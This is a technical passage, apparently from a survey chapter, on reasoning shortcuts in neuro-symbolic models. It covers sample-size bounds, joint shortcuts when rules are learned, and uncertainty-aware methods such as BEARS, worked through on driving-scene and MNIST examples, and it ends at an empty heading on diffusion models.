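A short calculation for $k = 2$ shows where the root comes from and which sampling assumption it needs. Let $e_{ij}$ be the share of objects that have the value $i$ but that the extractor reads as $j$. Suppose the two objects in each input come independently from the same source. With probability $e_{ij}^2$, both have the value $i$ and the extractor reads both as $j$. The label must then be wrong, because the rule distinguishes $(i,i)$ from $(j,j)$. There are $m(m-1)$ possible confusions between $m$ values, so

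$$R_Y \;\ge\; \sum_{i \ne j} e_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{R_C^2}{m(m-1)}$$

For ten digits this gives $R_C \le \sqrt{90\,R_Y}$. The bound guarantees a concept error of at most 10% only if the label error is at most about 0.011%. For a concept error of at most 1%, the label error must be a hundred times smaller.

The AND of two bits is one rule that behaves this badly. Suppose 10% of the bits are 1 and the extractor reads every bit as 0. It misreads 10% of the bits, but the label is wrong only when both bits are 1, which happens in 1% of the pairs. The mistake is visible only in these pairs, which appear once in every 100 training examples on average. If only 1% of the bits are 1, they appear once in every 10,000.

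This is also how the required sample grows in the theorem. To reach a concept error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$N \ge C_0\,\frac{\eta_1}{\varepsilon^k}\Big(\eta_2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon^k} + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + \eta_3\Big)$$

examples, provided that the trained model gets every training label right. The constants depend on $k$, the number of labels and the *Natarajan dimension*, a measure of how many different classifications the network can produce. For $k = 2$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 1% raises $1/\varepsilon^k$ from 100 to 10,000. The logarithm can at most double this increase, so the sample must be between 100 and 200 times as large. With four objects per input, $1/\varepsilon^k$ would rise by a factor of 10,000.

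Sums are much easier than this worst case, because misreading exactly one digit always changes the sum. If the concept error is $e$, exactly one digit is misread with probability $2e(1-e)$. A label error of 1% therefore requires $e$ to be below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The square-root bound limits $e$ to 95%, which rules out the higher range. Misreading one digit doesn't always change a product. Wang and colleagues note that changing (0,1,1) to (0,1,2) leaves the product at 0.

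All of these calculations require independence. In MNIST-EvenOdd, no digit appears with itself, so the bound does not apply and the task has shortcuts even though its rule is 2-unambiguous. An engineer who wants to use the bound must therefore check both how the training inputs were put together and which rule produced the labels.

### The derived constraint problem

The driving task has no shared extractor, so this bound does not apply to it. He and Li's condition is easier to apply to such tasks. They assume the network already groups its inputs correctly, giving two inputs the same output if and only if they have the same concept value. Training then only has to match each group to a concept name. In their *derived constraint satisfaction problem*, the groups are the variables and the concept names are the values. It resembles the problem used by Takemura and colleagues, but He and Li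 use it to derive error bounds and sample sizes.

They prove that a task is *learnable*, meaning that enough data can make the concept error as small as desired, if and only if this problem has one solution. If we treat each of the four driving scenes as a group, the solutions are the six invertible label-preserving maps, so no number of labelled images makes the task learnable.

#### Sample size when there is one solution

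Suppose there are $|B|$ possible combinations of concepts in an input, and each has a probability of at least $\kappa$. The probability that $N$ examples miss a particular combination is at most $(1-\kappa)^N$, so the probability that they miss any is at most $|B|\,e^{-\kappa N}$. This is below $\varepsilon$ if

$$N > \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{|B|}{\varepsilon}$$

Once every combination has appeared, only the correct names fit. For 100 equally likely digit pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 920 examples are enough.

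Rare combinations still increase the number of examples needed, because they make $\kappa$ small, even though this formula looks far smaller than the $1/\varepsilon^k$ of Wang and colleagues. In the AND example with 1% ones, the rarest pair has probability 0.0001, so $1/\kappa$ is again 10,000. The formula also leaves out the examples needed to learn to tell a 4 from a 9, because it assumes that the network has already sorted the digits.

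#### Error when there are several solutions

If there are several solutions, He and Li define the *disagreement*, $d$, as the number of variables on which the solutions do not all agree. They bound the average concept error of the solutions by $d/L$, where $L$ is the number of concept values. In the driving task, the six solutions disagree on three of the four scenes, so the bound is 0.75. The actual average is 0.5 if the scenes are equally common, because each "stop" scene has the wrong name in four of the six solutions.

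He and Li use modular addition to illustrate the difference between disagreement and the number of solutions. The label is the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by $k$. The table adds the average error over all solutions, assuming the digits are equally common.

| Divisor $k$ | Solutions | Digits on which they disagree | Bound $d/L$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
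| 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 144 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 28,800 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The tasks with $k = 9$ and $k = 10$ each have only one wrong solution, but the one for $k = 9$ just swaps 0 and 9, while the one for $k = 10$ shifts every digit by 5 and so gets all of them wrong.

The bound requires all values to be equally common, an unstated assumption in the proof. If 0 and 9 made up 90% of the images in the task with $k = 9$, swapping them would misread 90% of the images. The average error over the two solutions would be 45%, well above the bound of 20%.

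#### When the network merges concepts

The assumption that different concepts always get different outputs matters more. In He and Li's own experiment with $k = 2$, the network violated this assumption by reading nearly all odd digits as 0 and most even digits as 9. Without the assumption, the task has about 19.5 million solutions instead of 28,800.

Whether a task counts as learnable can depend on whether merging is allowed. The sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3 have only one shortcut, which reads both 0 and 2 as 1. He and Li's assumption excludes this shortcut, so the task is learnable by their criterion, yet the 2023 results for the Semantic Loss match it. He and Li suggest that pretraining can make a network keep the groups separate, and they leave the case of more general networks open.

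Their experiments with combined tasks support the theory where the solution is unique. A sum's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder after division by 12, and only the correct reading of the digits fits all of these. The network trained on both tasks read each digit correctly at least 94% of the time. Remainders after division by 2 and by 3 are equivalent to a remainder after division by 6, which leaves 16 solutions that agree only on the digits 4 and 5. The network trained on these two tasks read even those digits correctly only about 60% of the time. Merging may again be the reason, since it allows further solutions in which 4 and 5 are misread.

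On BDD-OIA, He and Li count 74,240 solutions that differ on 15 of the 21 concepts. In their experiment, DeepProbLog had a concept accuracy of 0.0% and a label accuracy of 44.7%, compared with 57.7% and 69.0% in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. These two tests of the same method differ so much that they provide little evidence about which concepts the labels determine.

### Scenes that never occur in training

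For an unrestricted extractor, the statistical results and the remapping count largely agree. The knowledge complexity is at its maximum exactly when each label that occurs corresponds to only one concept vector. If every concept vector also occurs in training, the identity is the only remapping counted exactly when the same condition holds.

The risks in this section and the count treat a scene differently when its combination of concepts is missing from the training data. All the risks are averages over the training distribution, so a scene with probability zero contributes nothing to them, whereas the count requires the extractor to be correct on that scene too. Marconato and colleagues make the same distinction in their overview, noting that He and Li's solutions cover only shortcuts that affect the concept risk on the training distribution.

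In the four-label version of the driving task, the labels distinguish the reasons for stopping. If a red light and a pedestrian never appear together in training, only three labels occur, and each has one concept vector. The knowledge complexity is therefore 3, the maximum, and an extractor with zero label risk must have zero concept risk. But the extractor can map the missing scene to any of the four vectors, so the count of label-preserving maps is four, and three of them are shortcuts.

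When a pedestrian and a red light are both present, one of the three outputs only the red light, the error that would make the ambulance drive at the pedestrian. The concept risk on the training distribution is still zero, so collecting more images from the same distribution would never reveal this error.

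## When the rules are learned along with the concepts

The counts so far are for a known driving rule. Often nobody has written the rules down, and a model must learn them from the same labels as the concepts. Concept bottleneck models do this by training a scoring layer on top of the concepts. Deep Symbolic Learning learns a truth table that lists a label for every concept vector. The labels then have to determine both what the concepts mean and how they lead to a decision.

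In their 2025 paper, Bortolotti and colleagues describe such a model by a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the concept remapping and $\beta$ is the learned inference layer. If the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, a deterministic pair is optimal when

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the support}$$

This is the earlier condition, except that $\beta$ no longer has to equal the true layer $\beta^*$. A pair that meets it is a *fitting pair*.

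### Why exact recovery is too much to ask

Let $\varphi$ be any invertible map on the concept vectors. If the extractor applies $\varphi$ and the learned rule undoes it, every label stays correct:

$$(\beta^* \circ \varphi^{-1})(\varphi(g)) = \beta^*(g)$$

The driving task has four concept vectors and therefore $4! = 24$ invertible maps, each with a rule that compensates for it. More detailed labels would not help, because the same argument works even if every scene has its own label.

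Some of these alternatives are harmless. Suppose a model's first output is 1 when there is *no* red light, and its learned rule is "stop if the first output is 0 or the second is 1". The model has learned the right concepts and the right rule, but with the values of one concept reversed. Training doesn't specify which output represents red lights or which value means "present", so a user has to name the learned concepts after training by comparing them with some annotated images.

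Bortolotti and colleagues therefore ask for less than exact recovery. A model has the *intended semantics* if there is a reordering of the concepts, $P_\pi$, and an invertible renaming $\psi_i$ of each concept's values such that

$$\alpha(g) = (\psi \circ P_\pi)(g) \qquad\qquad \beta(c) = (\beta^* \circ P_\pi^{-1} \circ \psi^{-1})(c)$$

for all concept vectors, including those missing from training. Each learned concept then corresponds to exactly one true concept, and the rule reverses the reordering and renaming before it applies the true rule. The definition treats all such pairs as equivalent to the true pair $(\mathrm{id}, \beta^*)$. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is an optimal pair that is not equivalent to it.

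In the driving task, a model can independently swap the two concepts, flip the values of "red light", and flip the values of "pedestrian". These three choices give $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 8$ equivalent pairs. If a model has the intended semantics, two annotated images are enough to tell which of the eight it has learned. An image of an empty road shows which values mean "absent", and an image with only a pedestrian shows which output responds to pedestrians.

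The other 16 invertible maps are joint shortcuts. One of them swaps only (1,0) and (1,1), so the first output still correctly indicates a red light, but the second is 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present. Someone who sees only the second output cannot tell whether there is a pedestrian, even after renaming its two values. The two outputs together still determine the scene, so preserving the information is not enough to meet the definition.

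### Counting joint shortcuts

The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is the number of fitting pairs minus the number with the intended semantics:

$$\sum_{(\alpha, \beta)} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(G)} (\beta \circ \alpha)(g) = \beta^*(g) \Big\} - C[\mathcal{G}]$$

For an unrestricted extractor, Bortolotti and colleagues calculate the subtracted term as

$$C[\mathcal{G}] = \prod_{\xi} m(\xi)! \times \prod_{i=1}^{k} |\mathcal{G}_i|!$$

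where $|\mathcal{G}_i|$ is the number of values of concept $i$ and $m(\xi)$ is the number of concepts that have $\xi$ values. The first product counts the reorderings, since only concepts with equally many values can trade places, and the second counts the renamings. Two yes-or-no concepts give $2! \cdot 2! \cdot 2! = 8$, which matches the direct count.

We can count the fitting pairs for the driving task one rule at a time. A rule assigns "stop" or "go" to each of the four learned vectors, so there are $2^4 = 16$ rules. If a rule assigns "stop" to $s$ vectors, each of the three true "stop" scenes can map to any of those $s$ vectors, and the empty road can map to any of the other $4 - s$. The rule therefore fits $s^3(4-s)$ maps.

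| Vectors the rule sends to "stop" | Rules | Maps that fit each rule | Fitting pairs | With intended semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 96 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 27 | 108 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | | 216 | 8 |

There are 216 fitting pairs, compared with 27 maps when the rule is fixed. Of the pairs, $216 - 8 = 208$ are joint shortcuts. In 100 of these shortcuts, the rule is correct up to renaming and only the concepts are wrong. In the other 108, both are wrong. For example, the first output may mean "there is a reason to stop", while the second is always 0 and the rule is "stop if the first output is 1".

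The most familiar confusion in this task is swapping "red light" and "pedestrian". Under the paper's definition, a model that makes this swap and uses the original rule has the intended semantics, because the rule treats the two concepts alike and needs no change to compensate. With the rule fixed, two of the 27 maps satisfy the definition, the identity and the swap. Yet the paper's corollary for fixed rules subtracts only 1, on the grounds that the true pair is the only one with the intended semantics, which is false for any rule in which two concepts are interchangeable.

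Subtracting 1 is still right for the fixed-rule case, but for a different reason. The designer names the outputs before training, and an ambulance that uses the output called "pedestrian" will rely on that name. If the outputs are named after training, the swap does no harm, because annotated images show which output is which.

### The parity of a sum

Joint shortcuts often make both the learned concepts and the learned rules simpler than the true ones. Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST-SumParity, the earlier task of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. One shortcut maps every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, which also works with the true rule.

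A learned rule can also go wrong. Suppose the training data contain all pairs of two even digits, of two odd digits, and of an odd digit followed by an even one. If even digits have the value 0 and odd digits the value 1, the rule "first value minus second value" gives 0, 0 and 1 for these three kinds of pair, which matches every training label. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a valid label. A rule learned as a truth table must assign one of the two labels to this kind of pair, but no training example determines which.

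A model that identifies all ten digits correctly can still learn the wrong rule. The training data omit 25 of the 100 digit pairs, and the truth-table entry for each missing pair can be either "odd" or "even". So $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, rules fit the training data.

With all 100 pairs in the training set, some rule fits the labels if and only if the shared extractor never gives an even digit and an odd digit the same value. If it read both a 4 and a 7 as 3, the pairs (4,4) and (4,7) would look the same but have different labels. Of the $10^{10}$ maps, about 834 million meet this condition, compared with about 19.5 million when the parity rule was fixed. Only $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ of the 834 million keep all ten digits apart, and exactly those have the intended semantics.

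Bortolotti and colleagues used an extended version of their counting tool to compare the two settings on smaller sets of digits. The larger counts are approximate.

| Digits | Shortcuts, rule fixed | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 63 | $1.1 \times 10^5$ | 127 |
| 0–5 | 2,980 | $4.5 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.7 \times 10^4$ |
| 0–7 | $2.6 \times 10^5$ | $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ | $4.2 \times 10^6$ |

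(The paper describes each range as one digit longer, but a direct calculation reproduces its numbers only for these ranges, and only if the model may also exchange the positions of the two digits.)

The third column exaggerates the difference. An extractor that outputs only two values uses four entries of the truth table, and the count includes every way of filling in the remaining entries as a separate shortcut. Ignoring those entries reduces the count for four digits from about 111,000 to about 120. The unused entries do not affect any prediction, but they would mislead anyone who read the learned table as an explanation.

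### When labels identify both parts

The earlier identifiability theorem also covers learned rules. Every model that attains maximum likelihood has the intended semantics if the input determines the concepts, the concepts determine the label, the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, and the inference layer satisfies extremality (mixing concept vectors with different labels makes it less confident). An optimal model must predict each label with certainty, so its rule must be deterministic on every concept vector that the extractor outputs with certainty. Extremality then excludes mixtures, as it does when the rule is fixed.

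If the rule and the names of the concepts are both fixed, no reordering or renaming is possible, so the only acceptable pair is $(\mathrm{id}, \beta^*)$. The theorem then reduces to the earlier statement that an optimal extractor must be correct on almost every training input.

The requirement that no deterministic joint shortcuts exist is much harder to meet than before. With two or more concepts and an unrestricted extractor, it never holds, because some invertible maps always mix the concepts. In the version of the driving task with four labels, one for each scene, the labels identify the concepts if the rule is fixed, but if the model learns the rule, 24 pairs fit and 16 of them are joint shortcuts.

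A restricted extractor can meet the requirement. Suppose each learned concept in the driving task depends only on the true concept in the same position. An empty road and a lone pedestrian have different labels, so the second learned concept must distinguish them, which means it either copies or flips "pedestrian". The same argument applies to "red light". All four remaining pairs have the intended semantics.

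This result holds only if all four scenes occur in training. If no training image shows both a red light and a pedestrian, the two outputs are still correct up to flipping, but the rule can assign either label to the missing scene. The number of fitting pairs doubles to eight, and four of them use the rule "stop if exactly one is present". A car with this rule would drive on when a pedestrian crosses at a red light. When the true rule was fixed, the same restricted extractor needed only the other three scenes. In general, a learned rule can be identified only if every concept vector occurs in training, because nothing else determines the label of a missing vector.

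For the sum of two digits, a shared extractor and all 100 pairs are enough. If the extractor gave two different digits the same value, replacing one with the other would change the true sum but not the predicted one. It must therefore keep all ten digits apart, and the 100 sums then determine the whole truth table. The extractor can still rename the digits in $10!$ ways. (The formula for $C[\mathcal{G}]$ gives $2! \cdot 10! \cdot 10!$ here, which is more than the number of fitting pairs. For a restricted extractor, we should subtract only the intended pairs that it can learn.)

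### What the models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues tested five kinds of model that learn their rules, and compared them with DeepProbLog, which was given the true ones:

- a concept bottleneck model without concept labels
- Deep Symbolic Learning, which applies its truth table with fuzzy logic
- a variant of Deep Symbolic Learning that uses probabilistic logic
- an ensemble that combines one learned rule with several extractors
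- a self-explaining neural network, which weights the concepts differently for each input and also reconstructs the input

On the digit tasks, all of them used a shared extractor, and the training set covered all 100 pairs. Each result is an average over five runs.

The learned concepts have no names, so the evaluation first matches them one-to-one with the true concepts, using an algorithm that finds the matching with the highest correlation. The concept score is the F1 score after this matching. For the rule score, the researchers translated the true concepts into the model's values, fed them to the learned layer and checked the labels it predicted. They also measured *collapse*, the share of concept values that the extractor never uses. The table gives the F1 scores for labels, concepts and rules, in that order.

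| Model | Sum | Parity of the sum | Collapse, parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule fixed | 0.98 / 0.99 / – | 0.99 / 0.43 / – | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.07 / 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.07 / 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.30 / 0.36 | 0.22 |
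| Self-explaining network | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.01 |

Three of the five models recovered the concepts and the rule almost completely on sums, where no joint shortcuts exist, but none did on parities. Rule scores of about 0.5 are no better than guessing between "odd" and "even".

The scores of Deep Symbolic Learning and its variant closely match the predicted shortcut. A collapse of 0.80 means that the extractor used only two of the ten digit values. If one value stands for all even digits and the other for all odd ones, the matching can pair each value with only one digit. Those two digits each have an F1 score of 1/3, because only a fifth of the images with that value show the digit, and the other eight digits score 0. The average over the ten digits is 0.067, compared with the measured 0.07.

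A model can also fail on a task that has no joint shortcuts. The concept bottleneck model in the table was trained with a small entropy term. Without that term, the model still scored 0.98 for sums, but only 0.74 for concepts and 0.37 for the rule. Training may have stopped short of the optimum, or the layer may have violated extremality.

The results were no better on more complex images. In a version of Clevr, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, each image had two to four objects and belonged to one of three classes, such as scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The concept bottleneck model and the probabilistic variant both scored 0.99 for labels, but their concept scores were 0.19 and 0.22 and their rule scores were 0.01. DeepProbLog, which was given the true rules, scored only 0.25 for concepts.

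On the BDD-OIA driving images, the concept bottleneck model scored 0.62 for labels, 0.43 for concepts and 0.42 for the rule. With labels this far from perfect, we cannot tell how much of the error comes from joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues could not run Deep Symbolic Learning on this dataset because its truth table would need an entry for each of the $2^{21}$ concept vectors.

### Digit pairs missing from training

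In a separate experiment on the subtraction example, the researchers trained the concept bottleneck model without any pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on exactly those pairs. They varied whether training included concept labels and whether it included direct examples of the rule, in which the inference layer receives true digit values and the correct label.

| Concept labels | Rule examples | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, new pairs | Rule, new pairs |
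|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.01 is much worse than guessing. The model labelled almost every new pair "even", as it would if it had learned a rule like subtraction. Concept labels alone raised the score only to 0.40, which is consistent with the 25 undetermined entries in the truth table.

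The second row is harder to explain. If the layer had learned the complete parity rule, the familiar pairs would have forced the shared extractor to distinguish even digits from odd ones, and the model would have labeled the new pairs correctly too. Either the rule examples left out the new combinations, as the notation in the paper's appendix suggests, or the layer did not learn them.

Only the model with both kinds of supervision labelled the new pairs well. Its rule score was 0.69, varying by 0.27 between runs, and Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that even this model lacks the intended semantics.

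### Remedies when the rule is learned

The remedies for fixed rules can also reduce the number of fitting pairs when the model learns the rule, but they leave more possibilities than when the rule is fixed. The table shows this for the driving task with an unrestricted extractor and all four scenes. The last column gives the number of remaining pairs that have the intended semantics.

| Added information | Maps left, rule fixed | Pairs left, rule learned | Intended pairs |
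|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 216 | 8 |
| Ambulance task, with its rule also learned | 4 | 120 | 8 |
| Reconstruction | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| "Red light" labelled in every scene | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Examples of the complete rule | 27 | 27 | 2 |
| Both concepts labelled in every scene | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding tasks helps much less when the rules are also learned, because each task adds another rule that can adapt to the wrong concepts. All 24 invertible maps remain no matter how many tasks the designer adds. Labelling both concepts in every scene leaves only the true pair, provided the data include all four scenes. If red lights and pedestrians always appeared together, perfect concept labels would still allow four rules, including "stop if there is a red light" and "stop if there is a pedestrian".

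Bortolotti and colleagues tried several remedies with the concept bottleneck model on the parity task. Concept labels improved both the concepts and the rule, and reduced collapse. Adding reconstruction, an entropy term or contrastive learning did not improve the concepts or the rule, and neither did combining all three. Examples of the rule did not help either, which is unsurprising because this task has shortcuts even with the rule fixed.

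The failure of reconstruction is more surprising, because in theory reconstruction alone rules out every joint shortcut on this task. If it works as intended, a shared extractor must keep all ten digits apart, and every extractor that does so here has the intended semantics. The experiment gave reconstruction a weight of only 0.01 in the training objective, which may have been too little to move the model away from a simple solution that predicts every label correctly.

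Contrastive learning reduced collapse both here and on Clevr, but a model can use all ten values without recognising any digit. For example, it could divide the images of odd digits among five values according to the handwriting. The collapse score would be zero, and the parity of every sum would still be correct.

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that remedies that work with fixed rules fail when the model learns the rules. Their evidence for this is limited because the successes with fixed rules came from different tasks. On MNIST-EvenOdd, for instance, entropy and reconstruction also failed without concept labels. A fair test would apply the same remedies to one task, once with the rule fixed and once with it learned.

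## Representing uncertainty over concepts that labels cannot settle

Removing every shortcut usually requires concept labels or a restricted extractor, and a designer may have neither. Even when the rule is known, stop-or-go labels leave 27 remappings of the driving scenes. Ordinary training tends to produce one of them, and the network assigns high confidence to its concepts whether or not they are correct. A model could instead spread its probability over several remappings, so that its output shows which concepts the labels do not determine.

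### Confusion sets and the uniform target

Let $\mathcal{A}^*$ be the set of label-preserving maps under consideration. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, define the *confusion set* of a ground-truth vector $g$ as all the vectors to which these maps send it:

$$\mathcal{V}(g) = \{\alpha(g) : \alpha \in \mathcal{A}^*\}$$

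With all 27 maps, the confusion set of an empty road contains only (0,0). A lone pedestrian, a lone red light and a scene with both share the confusion set {(1,0), (0,1), (1,1)}.

For such cases, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, propose aiming for the model whose concepts have the highest entropy given the true scene, among all models that predict the labels perfectly. In the driving task, this model is certain about empty roads and gives each of the three "stop" vectors a probability of 1/3 on every "stop" image. Van Krieken and colleagues use a weaker criterion, calling a model shortcut-aware if it can represent some mixture in which every map in $\mathcal{A}^*$ has positive weight.

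The data cannot justify the equal weights. Every label-preserving map gives the observed labels a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the maps have the same relative weights after training as before. A uniform target therefore expresses a prior belief that the possible readings are equally plausible, and this belief depends on several choices:

- **The candidate maps.** If the designer considers only the identity and the swap, a lone pedestrian gets (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 1/2 each, and a scene with both concepts stays certain.
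- **The vocabulary.** Under the uniform target, "pedestrian" has a probability of 2/3 on every "stop" image. If the designer splits it into "adult" and "child", there are seven "stop" vectors, and the probability that somebody is on the road rises to 6/7.
- **The frequency of the scenes.** With the earlier rates of 10% for red lights and 30% for pedestrians, 27% of "stop" images contain a red light and 81% contain a pedestrian. The uniform target gives both concepts 67%.

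### Two bits that depend on each other

Many networks cannot represent the mixtures that this target requires. For example, suppose a shared extractor reads two bits and the label is their XOR. Only the identity and the map that flips both bits fit the labels. For a pair of images showing a 0 and then a 1, an equal mixture of the two maps assigns probability 1/2 to each of (0,1) and (1,0), and probability 0 to both (0,0) and (1,1).

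Most neuro-symbolic predictors treat the concepts as independent once the image is given. Let $u$ and $v$ be the probabilities that the first and the second bit are 1. Matching the mixture requires $u = v = 1/2$, but all four vectors then have a probability of 1/4, and the correct label has only 1/2. In general, the probability of the wrong label for this pair is

$$uv + (1-u)(1-v)$$

The first term is zero only if one of the bits is certainly 0, and the second only if one is certainly 1. To predict the label perfectly, the network must therefore assign probability 1 to either (0,1) or (1,0).

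Van Krieken and colleagues trained such a network 20 times on handwritten 0s and 1s. All 20 runs learned the labels, and 11 learned the flip. To measure overconfidence, they used the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages across groups the gap between confidence and accuracy. The ECE is close to 0 for a confident network with the correct concepts and close to 1 for a confident network with the flip. It averaged 0.55 over the 20 runs, as expected with 11 flips.

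A network that can represent the mixture still needs a reason to learn it. Van Krieken and colleagues tested a *joint* network, which has one output for each of the four vectors, and an *autoregressive* network, which predicts the first bit and then the second bit given the first. They trained each with the ordinary label loss and with a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over the label class:

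$$-\frac{1}{|C_y|}\sum_{c \,\in\, C_y} \log\big(|C_y|\; p(c \mid x)\big)$$

They also used a task in which the label is 0 if both digits are 1, and 1 otherwise. A shared extractor has no shortcuts on this task, because it can learn what a 1 looks like from the pairs with label 0.

| Network and loss | XOR: label accuracy | XOR: concept ECE | Second task: concept accuracy | Second task: concept ECE |
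|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, label loss | 99.8% | 0.55 | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Independent, uniform loss | 51.5% | 0.29 | 46.3% | 0.30 |
| Joint, label loss | 99.7% | 0.45 | 69.3% | 0.30 |
| Joint, uniform loss | 99.7% | 0.07 | 75.7% | 0.01 |
| Autoregressive, label loss | 99.9% | 0.55 | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Autoregressive, uniform loss | 99.9% | 0.10 | 88.8% | 0.15 |

On XOR, the uniform loss greatly reduced overconfidence in the two more expressive networks. The independent network failed to learn the labels with this loss because its best solution is to give each bit a probability of 1/2 for every image.

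The second task shows the drawback of the uniform loss. The joint network reads both images together, so it has the same 27 label-preserving maps as in the driving task, with 0 and 1 exchanged. Its accuracy of 75.7% is about what a network would reach by reading both digits as 0 whenever the label is 1. The confidence of 2/3 that the uniform loss rewards is appropriate for such guesses, which explains the low ECE, but a shared extractor could have identified the digits. The autoregressive network did well on both tasks, but only with a different loss for each, so a designer would need to know in advance whether the task has shortcuts.

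### When independent predictions are enough

Van Krieken and colleagues prove how far the limitation extends. They assume yes-or-no concepts, inputs that determine the concepts and concepts that determine the label. They also allow the network to give each concept any probability on each image, so the result does not depend on the network's size. For a given set of maps $\mathcal{A}^*$, they prove two statements about networks that predict concepts independently:

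1. If the network can represent a mixture that gives every map positive weight, then each confusion set must consist of all the vectors obtained by fixing some concepts and leaving the others free.
2. The network can represent *every* mixture of the maps if and only if each confusion set contains either one vector or two vectors that differ in a single concept.

The first statement holds because an independent prediction fixes each concept that has a probability of 0 or 1 and leaves the others free, so every combination of the free concepts has positive probability. The confusion set contains exactly the vectors with positive probability, so it contains all these combinations, and they must all have the correct label. The second statement is stricter because two free concepts could be correlated, which an independent prediction cannot represent.

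With yes-or-no concepts, the number of concept vectors to which an independent network gives positive probability is always a power of two. The "stop" scenes have a confusion set of three vectors, so no independent network can mix all 27 driving maps. If annotators label "red light" in every scene, the four remaining maps can confuse only (1,0) with (1,1). Because these vectors differ only in "pedestrian", an independent network can represent every mixture of those maps.

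In 2025, Faronius and Dos Martires used the second task above to question whether independence matters in practice, and judged independent networks more favourably. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts for an independent network. They also acknowledge that languages such as DeepProbLog can represent dependencies if the programmer adds a hidden random choice, such as a coin toss that decides whether to flip both bits. The standard benchmarks use fixed programs without such additions.

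### Ensembles that disagree

Averaging several independent networks can also represent dependencies between concepts. If one network has learned the identity for XOR and another has learned the flip, averaging their predictions for complete concept vectors gives exactly the desired mixture. Averaging their predictions for each bit separately would lose the dependence again.

BEARS trains such an ensemble one network at a time. Network $t$ maximises

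$$\log p_t(y \mid x; K) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(C \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards concept predictions that differ from the ensemble's average, and the third rewards uncertainty within the new network. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ weight the last two terms.

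In theory, reaching the highest possible entropy may take as many networks as there are label-preserving maps. The driving task needs only three, each sending all "stop" scenes to a different "stop" vector. Marconato and colleagues used 5 to 10 networks in their experiments, so training took several times as long as for a single model.

Their first test was MNIST-Half, the earlier task with four sums of the digits 0 to 4. They compared BEARS with four general methods for reducing overconfidence, including an ordinary ensemble whose members do not have to disagree about the concepts. The table gives the average ECE for the concepts over five runs, first on the training sums and then on the other sums of these digits.

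| Method | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.87 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.87 |
| BEARS | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.32 |

BEARS roughly halved the error, but an ideal mixture would have an error near zero. The ensemble was uncertain about every digit value except 0. Uncertainty about an output of "1" is reasonable even though the training sums also determine how the network reads a 1. One of the two shortcuts reads a 3 as a 1, so the image may show either digit.

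On the BDD-OIA driving images, BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's average ECE over all 21 concepts from 0.84 to 0.58. Marconato and colleagues also report much larger improvements for three groups of concepts, such as a fall from 0.75 to 0.14 for those about driving on or stopping. The overall figure of 0.58 cannot be an average of the group figures, because the three groups together contain all 21 concepts and BEARS scored at most 0.14 on each group. ECE clearly fell, but the size of the fall depends on how one combines the concepts.

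If all members of an ensemble learn the same shortcut, they won't disagree in a way that reveals it. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) trained 20 networks on an XOR task without rewarding disagreement and divided them into two ensembles of ten. The first had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.589 and the second 0.005, because only the second happened to have equal numbers of networks that learned each of the two readings of the concepts.

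### Diffusion models

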